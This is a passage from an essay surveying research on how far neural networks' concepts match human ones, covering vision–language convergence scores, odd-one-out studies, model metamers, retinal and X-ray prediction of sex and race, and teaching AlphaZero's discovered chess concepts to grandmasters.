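With the strawberry, the two systems look almost identical, although they have no property in common. Their tables have a correlation of 0.98, every object has the same nearest neighbour in both, and the odd one out is the same in all four triplets. Replacing the strawberry with a lime doesn't change A's numbers, because a lime is also food, but B no longer groups the two fruits together. The correlation falls to 0.44, and the systems match on only two of the four nearest neighbours and two of the four triplets.

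A high score can therefore come from a set of objects whose properties happen to be correlated, as they often are in ordinary photographs.

### How much vision and language models agree

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with one another. Those that performed well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones differed more. To compare vision models with language models, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model, then counted how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours were the same in both models.

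More capable language models generally agreed better with vision models, but the best score was 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated systems would share about 0.1 neighbours, so the agreement is real, but it is far from a common representation. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

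*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can raise such scores. Larger networks have longer activation vectors, and some measures find more chance similarity between longer vectors. Larger networks also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every pair of layers across two networks and report the best match, so two 12-layer networks have 144 chances of a lucky match, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

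To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they knew the score τ that unrelated data would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For linear CKA, which measures how well the overall arrangements of two representations match, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the pairs matched more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis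 that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

Their contrast mixes two questions, because neighbour overlap is local and also doesn't depend on exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates them with a global measure that is based on relations rather than exact distances. The measure joins all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total length and checks whether two models' trees have the same links. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), larger models shared more links, but the trend was weaker when the links also had to be similar in length. So the models may be converging on relations, both locally and globally, without converging on distances.

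### More pictures, less agreement

In a sample of only a thousand pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be a lorry for both the vision model and the language model, because the sample contains no better match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) added more candidates. In a large collection, the two models might find different but sensible matches, such as a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption that names the same model of car for the language model.

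With k = 10, the overlap fell from 0.135 for 1,024 pictures to 0.008 for 15 million. The lower figure is still thousands of times what chance would give, but it means that vision and language models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so having more candidates doesn't by itself make the measure fail. When Koepke and colleagues set k to one hundredth of the collection's size, the agreement between vision and language models held steady too. The two kinds of model agree mostly on a rough division into categories.

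The gap between vision and language models might come from the captions, which may leave out details such as a car's pose. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. Longer captions made the models more alike, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Even then, the correlation between similarity matrices for vision and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of that between vision models. On CKA, which gives most weight to the largest differences between pictures, the figure was 83 to 92 per cent. Missing information probably explains part of the gap, but if it explained all of it, longer captions should have kept helping.

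Koepke and colleagues describe vision and language models as having overlapping *Umwelten*, an idea close to ecological psychology. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used *Umwelt* to mean the world as a particular animal perceives it. A tick perceives differences in warmth, for example, and a bat perceives echoes.

Researchers also dispute whether more capable language models align more closely with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the newest ones no longer followed the earlier trend when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. That trend predicted their alignment with vision models less accurately than their average alignment would have.

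*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) attributes the problem to the captions instead. Among 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and alignment with a vision model was 0.46 on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions, but 0.66 on careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so how clean the captions are seems to matter more than how long they are. Alignment also rose with scores on a science test, but was not significantly related to mathematics scores.

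On good captions, the overlap between vision and language models passed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. It also exceeded the overlap between the picture and text halves of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. But these measurements also used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours. They restore the evidence for the trend in coarse structure but do not answer Koepke and colleagues' main objection.

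Size may not be the best route to agreement. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that networks trained separately on pictures and text will learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the pictures and text depict the same world and the pairs of inputs that each network learns to treat as related correspond to the same states of that world. Ordinary next-word prediction doesn't meet the second condition well. A text network with 109 million weights, trained in a way closer to the theorem's conditions, aligned with vision better than language models 660 times its size, which suggests that size is not the main cause of convergence.

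### The same choices for different reasons

The best data for comparing networks with people come from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), 12,340 participants made 4.7 million choices about which of three photographed objects was the odd one out. People often disagree about the answer. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates that even a perfect model of the average person would predict only about 68 per cent of individual choices, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

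Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, asked which properties lie behind the choices. They treated VGG-16, an image classifier, as another participant and computed its answers to 20 million triplets. Separately for people and the network, they gave each object a short list of non-negative numbers and adjusted the lists until the dot products between them predicted the choices. Each position in the list is a dimension. It took 68 dimensions to predict people's choices and 70 to predict the network's.

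The two similarity matrices had a correlation of 0.55. Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, with labels such as "food-related", "round" and "green", and the best-matched pairs had correlations of up to 0.80. But two experts who didn't know which dimensions came from people judged that most of the human dimensions concerned what an object is, while the network's more often concerned how it looks or a mixture of both.

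Even well-matched dimensions differed. The human dimension for animals was high for all sorts of animals, but the network's counterpart was low for some animals and high for cages and wire mesh, perhaps because these often surround animals in photographs.

Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, the person and the network picked the same object for different reasons, as the two systems did with the cherry and the strawberry. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did. One of them, CLIP, had a smaller bias, so training on captions may bring a network somewhat closer to people without making it match them.

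Language models can take the same test. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues collected odd-one-out choices from ChatGPT-3.5, which takes text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which takes text and images. Each model's choices yielded 66 dimensions, most of them easy to interpret, and both sets aligned strongly with the human dimensions. They also aligned with activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places.

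*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions that come from people's own judgements. Some have familiar labels, such as "animal-related" and "red", but others, such as "decay-related or grainy" and "oriented or many things", match no ordinary concept. A network's dimension could therefore be hard to name and still be human-like.

Agreement also depends on the kind of property. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' ratings were close to people's on properties such as emotion, but less close on the senses and movement. GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-3.5 did, which the researchers link to its training on pictures. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* also found that language models differed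 from people on visual dimensions. Both results fit the ecological account, which treats text as a language model's environment.

### Judging rocks

Rocks are a harder test than cherries and spanners, since few people have names for the differences between rocks. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had several models rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs of photographs from a set of 360 rocks. They used each model's ratings to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, then rotated and stretched that space to fit the dimensions people use.

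GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for the difference between red and green. Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 0.75 on that dimension, while the image classifier ResNet-50 scored almost zero. Rotating a space to fit inflates the scores somewhat, but with 360 rocks and only eight dimensions, it couldn't produce correlations of 0.9 from unrelated data.

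When Sanders and colleagues represented GPT-4o's ratings in ten dimensions instead of eight, the model's score for red and green rose to 0.80. The ratings did reflect the colour difference, but too weakly for it to show up clearly in eight dimensions. Two systems can therefore use the same properties and still disagree overall because they weight them differently. A single alignment score can miss this, as well as the opposite problem that Mahner and colleagues found.

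The positions derived from GPT-4o and Llama 4 also predicted how people sorted 120 rocks into categories better than positions derived from people's own ratings. This can happen because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, and a model that rates every pair consistently can match the average person's judgment more closely than a few individuals' ratings do. The result shows that the models' dimensions are useful for predicting people's judgments, but not that the models perceive rocks more like people than people do.

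### Training networks towards human judgements

Researchers can also make a network more human-like on purpose. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) introduced AligNet, in which a teacher network learns from the human choices in THINGS and other networks then learn from the teacher. The researchers tested the resulting networks on new triplets at three levels of abstraction.

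The networks improved most on comparisons between broad categories and less on finer distinctions, where the original networks were far from human reliability. Any improvement on the finer distinctions is surprising, because the THINGS choices contain mostly coarse information. In another setting, participants agreed with one another 89 per cent of the time, and the trained networks agreed with the majority of participants more often than that. As with the rocks, this is possible because a majority vote removes individual quirks.

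So a network can become much more like people without changing its design or growing much larger. The success also shows that ordinary training had left a lot of room for improvement.

Networks whose broad categories resemble people's may be easier for people to interpret. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants had to locate SAE features from six image networks in new pictures. They scored 86 (chance is 50) for a network trained on labelled photographs, and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose networks of about the same size. The researchers suggest that the newer networks may have effective features that people can't easily understand. Across the six networks, scores rose with human agreement on broad categories (a correlation of 0.84) but not with agreement on fine visual detail. Six networks are too few to settle whether this pattern holds generally.

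### Human meanings in several pieces

A similarity score can be high even if no single feature matches a human concept. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for matches one concept at a time, using HowNet, a database in which experts describe words with a fixed set of basic meanings called sememes. For each sememe, they searched three language models for the SAE direction, or "atom", that picked out the entries described with that sememe.

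Their score, F1, combines precision (the share of the atom's entries that are correct) with recall (the share of the sememe's entries that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 100 entries have a sememe and an atom responds to 50 entries, 40 of which have that sememe, the atom's precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.53.

Only about 1 per cent of sememes needed just one atom. Most needed more than six, often from different layers. Sememes that covered more entries tended to need more atoms. Combinations of atoms matched the sememes much better than the best single atoms did, mainly because they found more of the entries. Hu and colleagues conclude that models build human meanings out of smaller pieces.

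The conclusion is plausible, but the rarity of single matches is stronger evidence for it than the success of the combinations, because a search that can keep adding atoms will nearly always beat the best single atom. The conclusion also depends on the SAE, which can split a broad feature into narrow ones, and on HowNet, where Hu and colleagues found annotations that seemed missing or wrong. Still, if the result is even roughly right, someone who looks for one direction per concept will usually find only part of the concept.

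### Images that only the network recognises

All these studies use pictures and words that people understand. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked which other inputs a network treats as the same. Metamers are physically different inputs that a system can't tell apart. For example, the eye responds to a screen's mix of red and green light as it would to pure yellow light. A network that only added two numbers would have metamers too, since 3 + 5 and 1 + 7 both give 8.

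Feather and colleagues made a metamer for a network by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the activations at a chosen layer almost exactly matched those for a natural photograph. The activations at every later layer also matched, so the network gave both pictures the same label. People then saw the metamer and chose among 16 categories. If the network was insensitive only to differences that people also miss, people should have recognised the object.

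People could usually recognize metamers made from early layers. For late layers of all ten standard image networks, their answers were close to chance, and many of the pictures looked like noise. The same happened with two speech networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise. Networks trained without labels did no better, nor did networks trained on repainted photographs to reduce their reliance on texture. The failures included some of the networks that were then best at predicting brain responses, so a network can do well on that test and still have features very unlike human ones.

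Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural pictures. Resistance to attack didn't fully explain the improvement, because among adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers.

The metamers that people couldn't recognise tended to be unrecognisable to other networks too. Adversarial examples differ, because those made for one network often fool others. If networks had all converged on the same non-human features, a metamer made for one network should have been recognisable to the others. Much of what makes these pictures unrecognisable therefore seems to be specific to each network.

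The pictures are very unlike the networks' training data, which limits the conclusion, because two systems could agree on every natural photograph and disagree only about noise. But that agreement wouldn't show that they have the same concept, since a person who has the concept of a dog doesn't apply it to static. Later work has begun to involve people in the search. *MAME*, for example, uses their perceptual responses to guide the exploration of metamers.

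### The world, human-made data or deliberate training

Networks and people agree most on broad categories and on obvious properties such as lightness. They agree much less on how to order things within a category, on the reasons for a choice, and on pictures unlike any photograph. The causes of the agreement are harder to separate.

Deliberate training is the clearest cause of networks' resemblance to people, because researchers can measure a network before and after it. Human-made data must also explain much of the resemblance. Language models do best on the properties people write about, and the one vision model in Mahner and colleagues' comparison that learned from captions relied less on appearance than the others did.

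The best evidence that the world contributes to this likeness is that vision models trained without text share coarse categories with language models trained without pictures. Macaques don't learn from text either, and *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) found partial agreement between the activity of their visual neurons, a vision model trained without labels, and a language model. The vision model was closest to the neurons. But the study relied heavily on networks trained to imitate the neurons, which may make the neurons look more like networks than they are.

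Photographs without captions still reflect human choices about what to photograph. People take many pictures of dogs and few of bare soil, and they put the dog in the middle. A better test would train a network on footage from cameras that nobody aims, such as ones left in a forest or carried by animals. If the network still separated animals from plants and rocks much as people do, neither captions nor photographers' choices could explain the similarity.

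## Can people learn the features that networks discover?

Saying that humans can't perceive a feature can mean three things. People can't learn to see the ultraviolet markings on a flower, because human eyes don't respond to ultraviolet light. A new birdwatcher can't tell two warblers apart by their songs, although the songs are clearly audible and an experienced birdwatcher distinguishes them at once. Most people can tell a friend's walk from a stranger's but have no word for the difference.

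Each problem has its own remedy. A suitable camera makes the ultraviolet markings visible, practice with feedback teaches the songs, and a new word would let people discuss the walk. People may fail to perceive a network's feature for any of these reasons, so their current failure is weak evidence about whether they could learn it.

### Changes too small to notice

Adversarial static seems to be the clearest example of a pattern too faint for people to notice. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether people respond to it anyway. In their main experiments, participants saw two nearly identical pictures, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both pictures were altered copies of the same photograph, so its visible contents couldn't determine the choice.

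In one experiment, the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck but something unrelated, such as an omelette. The researchers altered one copy to make networks lean towards "cat" and the other to make them lean towards "truck". They asked participants to pick the more cat-like copy in some rounds and the more truck-like copy in others. Someone who always picked the more distorted copy would give the same answer to both questions, so that habit couldn't produce the result.

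Participants agreed with the networks about 56 per cent of the time, averaged over changes of 2 to 16 brightness steps per pixel. With changes of only 2 steps, they agreed 52 per cent of the time, while a network that wasn't used to make the pictures agreed 85.3 per cent of the time. If people and the network each responded to the 2-step change in a share s of trials and guessed in the rest, their agreement would be s + (1 − s)/2, which means people responded to it in about 4 per cent of trials and the network in about 71 per cent.

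Earlier studies disagreed about whether people share any of this sensitivity. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could anticipate the labels machines would give to a wide range of adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and machines, and it fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and answer options. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. That explanation works less well for changes of 2 brightness steps, which give participants very little to base a guess on.

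People may be responding partly to ordinary shape. In another experiment, participants preferred alterations made with a transformer to those made with a convolutional network, an older design that scans a picture with small filters. The transformer's alterations contained more edges, and participants tended to choose the copy with stronger edges, but the correlation was only 0.16, so edges don't explain most of the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues think people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images.

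People can therefore barely detect these patterns. But a person who is right 52 times in 100 doesn't have a concept, because they can't reliably apply it to a new case. Seeing the pattern more clearly wouldn't be enough either. A computer can amplify the static until anyone can see it, but it then looks like coloured noise, and the person has the birdwatcher's problem of seeing a pattern they haven't learned.

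### Sex in photographs of the retina

Doctors photograph the fundus, the back of the eye, to look for disease. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues found that a network could also tell a patient's sex from these photographs. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that the network, trained on almost 1.8 million images, had an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen woman's photograph a higher score for "female" than a randomly chosen man's, so guessing would get 0.5. The same paper reports that ophthalmologists do no better than guessing.

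Other networks have done less well on other patients. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from a mixed clinical population and reached 0.80. Scans that show the retina's layers in depth raised this to 0.90, so some of the difference between the sexes may not be visible in a flat photograph. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a third network whose accuracy fell from 86.5 to 78.6 per cent on photographs from outside its original dataset. Some of what it had learned was probably specific to that dataset, but most of its ability carried over to the new photographs.

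People can see and name at least some of the differences between women's and men's fundus photographs. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women's photographs contain more green and blue, that the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) is more oval, and that one artery runs closer to the centre of vision. A simple statistical model that combined familiar measurements like these scored 0.78 on young adults, well below the network's 0.97. The two scores come from different groups of people, so the gap doesn't measure how much of what the network learned has no name.

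It is even possible that nothing in the network's knowledge is unfamiliar. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve in each sex, and the two averages differ by d times the spread. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With d = 0.4, one measurement scores 0.61, which a doctor could easily overlook. Combining n independent measurements of this quality multiplies d by √n, so ten of them score 0.81 and forty score 0.96. A doctor might be able to see and describe all forty and still be unable to weigh them up in their head. The obstacle would then be arithmetic, and a calculator would remove it.

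Ophthalmologists see many fundus photographs without learning to tell men's from women's. This is poor evidence that they couldn't learn, because they normally know the patient's sex already and have no reason to look for signs of it. A fair test would have trainees guess the patient's sex in thousands of photographs, tell them the answer after each guess, and then test them on photographs from another hospital.

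### Race in X-rays

Race prediction is harder to explain. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. They also did well on patients from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images.

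The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation. They tested how well each likely cue predicted race without the image, and what happened when they removed a cue from the image.

| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | about 0.95 |

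None of these cues comes close to explaining the result. The networks also kept their accuracy when all the training images came from one machine or one hospital, which suggests that differences in equipment don't explain it either.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, has more detail on where in the picture the information is. The researchers divided each chest X-ray into nine squares. Blanking out any one square left the score at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks trained on only the top middle square scored 0.88, and those trained on only the bottom middle square scored 0.60. In another test, the researchers removed the coarse structure of the images and kept the fine detail. The networks still did well on pictures so degraded that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

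That last result suggests a pattern too fine for people to see, but networks trained on blurred images, which lack the fine detail, also did well until the blur became obvious. The information seems to be spread over the whole picture and over both coarse and fine detail, so human eyesight is unlikely to be the only obstacle. It is also uncertain whether doctors could learn the difference. Gichoya and colleagues describe a widespread, tacit belief among radiologists that the task is almost impossible, but such a belief is weaker evidence than a training experiment.

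Studies of the heart have made more progress in finding the cues. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks could predict race very accurately from single MRI images of the heart. The networks relied mostly on areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, and on image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images and fell when they cropped the images tightly around the heart. Radiologists can see the fat under the skin, but have little reason to study it when examining a heart. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks given heart ultrasounds predicted age and sex well across hospitals, but their predictions of race were less accurate and generalised poorly. These networks seemed to infer race from known differences between the groups of patients.

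These findings don't apply directly to chest X-rays, where Gichoya and colleagues looked for such differences and found too little to explain the scores. But they make it less likely that networks have a single hidden feature for race. Race is a social category, and Banerjee and colleagues note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. A network that predicts race is probably combining many physical and technical differences that correlate with it in American hospitals.

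The same team found that a network trained only to detect disease contained information about race. A probe trained on its activations to predict whether patients were Black scored 0.86, though that doesn't show that the network uses the information for diagnosis. If a network did use it and made more mistakes on Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays wouldn't notice. An auditor who can't see race in an X-ray could still find the problem by using patients' records to compare error rates by race.

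### Finding new ideas in AlphaZero

Chess players can see every piece on the board, so any concept that a strong program has and people lack must be one they haven't learned. McGrath and colleagues had searched AlphaZero for concepts that players already use, and Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then looked for unfamiliar ones in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

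AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the search produces a best line of play and several poorer ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept is a direction v in the network's activations, and that a good plan scores higher on it than a bad plan does. They looked for the v that minimises ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of its entries, subject to

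v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the best line and of a poorer one. (The difference needs some minimum size, since otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition.) Minimising the sum drives most entries to zero.

In a network with three neurons and two steps of play, the best line might give activations (2, 1, 5) and then (3, 1, 4), while a poorer line gives (1, 1, 5) and then (1, 2, 4). If the difference along v must be at least 1 at each step, the smallest solution is v = (1, 0, 0), because only the first neuron is more active in the better line at both steps. AlphaZero's main layer has 16,384 neurons, and the real method compares the best line with several alternatives that branch off at different moves. For plans that work by preventing something, the method reverses the inequality.

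To find concepts that are hard even for AlphaZero, the researchers used positions where two late versions of it, one slightly stronger, rated different moves as best. They then applied two filters to the candidate concepts.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers used an early version of AlphaZero as a student. The student had to understand chess but choose the same move as the finished version in less than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. The researchers trained it on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students learned much more from the positions that illustrated a concept, and 50 rounds of this training could match 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. The test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

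The test of novelty asked whether AlphaZero's games describe a concept better than human games do. The researchers fed both sets of games through the network, took the k main directions of each set of activations, and rebuilt v as well as they could from each. The novelty score is

(error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games),

and a concept passed only if the score was positive for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters. The score is a sensible measure, but it compares games and not minds. A grandmaster may know an idea that rarely gets the chance to appear on the board.

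The decision to search the network's late layers fits a result from another chess program. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read human concepts such as control of the centre from the early layers of a grandmaster-level transformer with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy from the deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as alien. Accuracy may also have fallen because the deeper layers had discarded information no longer needed to choose a move.

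### Teaching four grandmasters

The four people who tried to learn the concepts were all current or former world champions of some kind. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Each player had three or four concepts to learn, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players never received a name or description for any concept.

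| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their overall score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further forward, provoked Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pushed pawn weakens the black king's defences, though the detour looks like a waste of time. A few moves later White gives up the queen, which players value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. This leaves White better if Black has pushed the pawn, but losing otherwise. The player who studied this concept solved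 none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

Pure luck is unlikely to explain these gains, but it seems harder to rule out than the published standard error implies. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero.

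A bigger problem is that after seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general, rather than the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that players at this level search for unobvious ideas anyway. They controlled for this problem with the student network by comparing against lessons with random positions, but had no such control for the players. Comparing the players with a second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would show how much of the gain came from the concepts. Puzzle difficulty is less of a worry because the researchers assigned puzzles to the two stages at random, but with four puzzles per concept, one stage could still have had harder puzzles.

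The results are still the best evidence that people can learn something a network discovered on its own, but they don't show what that something was. Schut and colleagues concede that the common element in two puzzles for the same concept isn't obvious, and warn that their descriptions may miss some of the concept's depth. They also found links between the concept and the familiar ones of gaining space and recapturing pieces. A champion who solves new puzzles of this kind may have learned one new concept, or several old ones and a better sense of when to break the usual rules.

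The second possibility fits the researchers' account of how AlphaZero differs from people. AlphaZero gives less weight to the point value of pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. The researchers suggest that human players also learn to exploit opponents who are weaker, tired or short of time, while AlphaZero only learned to play well. An ecological psychologist would similarly point out that people and AlphaZero learned on the same board but against different opponents.

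### New words for model concepts

The grandmasters managed without words because they could learn from examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that most communication between people and models will need new words. On this view, a model's concepts are like the warm, sociable cosiness that Dutch speakers call *gezelligheid*, which English speakers have to explain each time because they have no word for it.

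A new word would also discourage people from assuming too much. If researchers find a neuron that roughly tracks whether a review is positive and call it the "sentiment neuron", readers will assume it matches the human concept of sentiment. Calling it sentiment_M, with M for machine, reminds them that it may differ. This would also have helped with the "coffee" feature that responded to coffins.

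Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words for new concepts, because describing them at greater length with existing words is always possible but impractical. Without the word "house", someone would have to describe a house every time, and could never form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They also argue that a full map of a network's features would not replace new words, since biologists have the complete wiring diagram of a small worm's nervous system and still don't understand the worm.

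To show that the idea can work, the researchers taught a language model new words. For each word, they added a token and trained only its starting vector on examples of preferred responses, leaving the model's weights unchanged. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. A third, good_M, stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, and prompts using it helped show what the model favours.

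The first two words bring human concepts into the model, which is useful for control, but people aren't learning from the network. Only good_M conveys a concept from the model to people, and it starts from a notion they already have. Unlike the chess study, none of these tests measures whether a person can learn an unfamiliar concept and apply it to new cases.

Hewitt and colleagues say that naming a concept isn't the same as understanding it. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what is slightly beyond their present ability, and conclude that a good new word should refer to something within reach. This explains why Schut and colleagues taught champions. It is less encouraging for people who have to supervise a system far better than any person at its task, because its concepts may be out of their reach.

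### What success and failure would show

If people can reliably apply a network's feature to new cases after training, that would support the broad version of Wentworth's view, that people can acquire the concepts they lack. It wouldn't show that people had the concept all along, or that they now use the same one as the network. Trainees might learn to tell men's eyes from women's by the oval disc while the network relied mainly on something else. Researchers could test this by choosing photographs in which the disc suggests one sex and the network predicts the other, then checking whether the trainees' answers match the disc or the network.

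Success also depends on which features researchers choose to teach and whom they teach. Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that another network could learn quickly, and recruited some of the world's best chess players. Their result shows that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge is teachable, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

Failure is harder to interpret because it can have several causes. Suppose trainees are still guessing after seeing ten thousand fundus photographs. If they succeed once a computer exaggerates the differences, the pattern was too faint for them to see. If they can judge each cue but can't combine them, they need a formula. If neither kind of help works, and the network's accuracy collapses on photographs from a different camera, the network was probably relying on an artefact of the first camera. There would be good evidence of a real pattern that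 people can't learn only if the network kept working everywhere and people failed with every kind of help. Networks with different designs would also have to learn the same pattern before it counted much against Wentworth.

People can sometimes test a feature that they can't learn to recognize. If a protein model had a feature that was active on known binding sites and also on a stretch of protein with no known function, a laboratory could test whether that stretch binds anything. A positive result would establish that the feature tracks something real, even if nobody could spot it in the protein's amino acid sequence. Accurate predictions alone don't show biologists that a feature tracks something real, a situation Boge calls the Actually Smart Hans problem.
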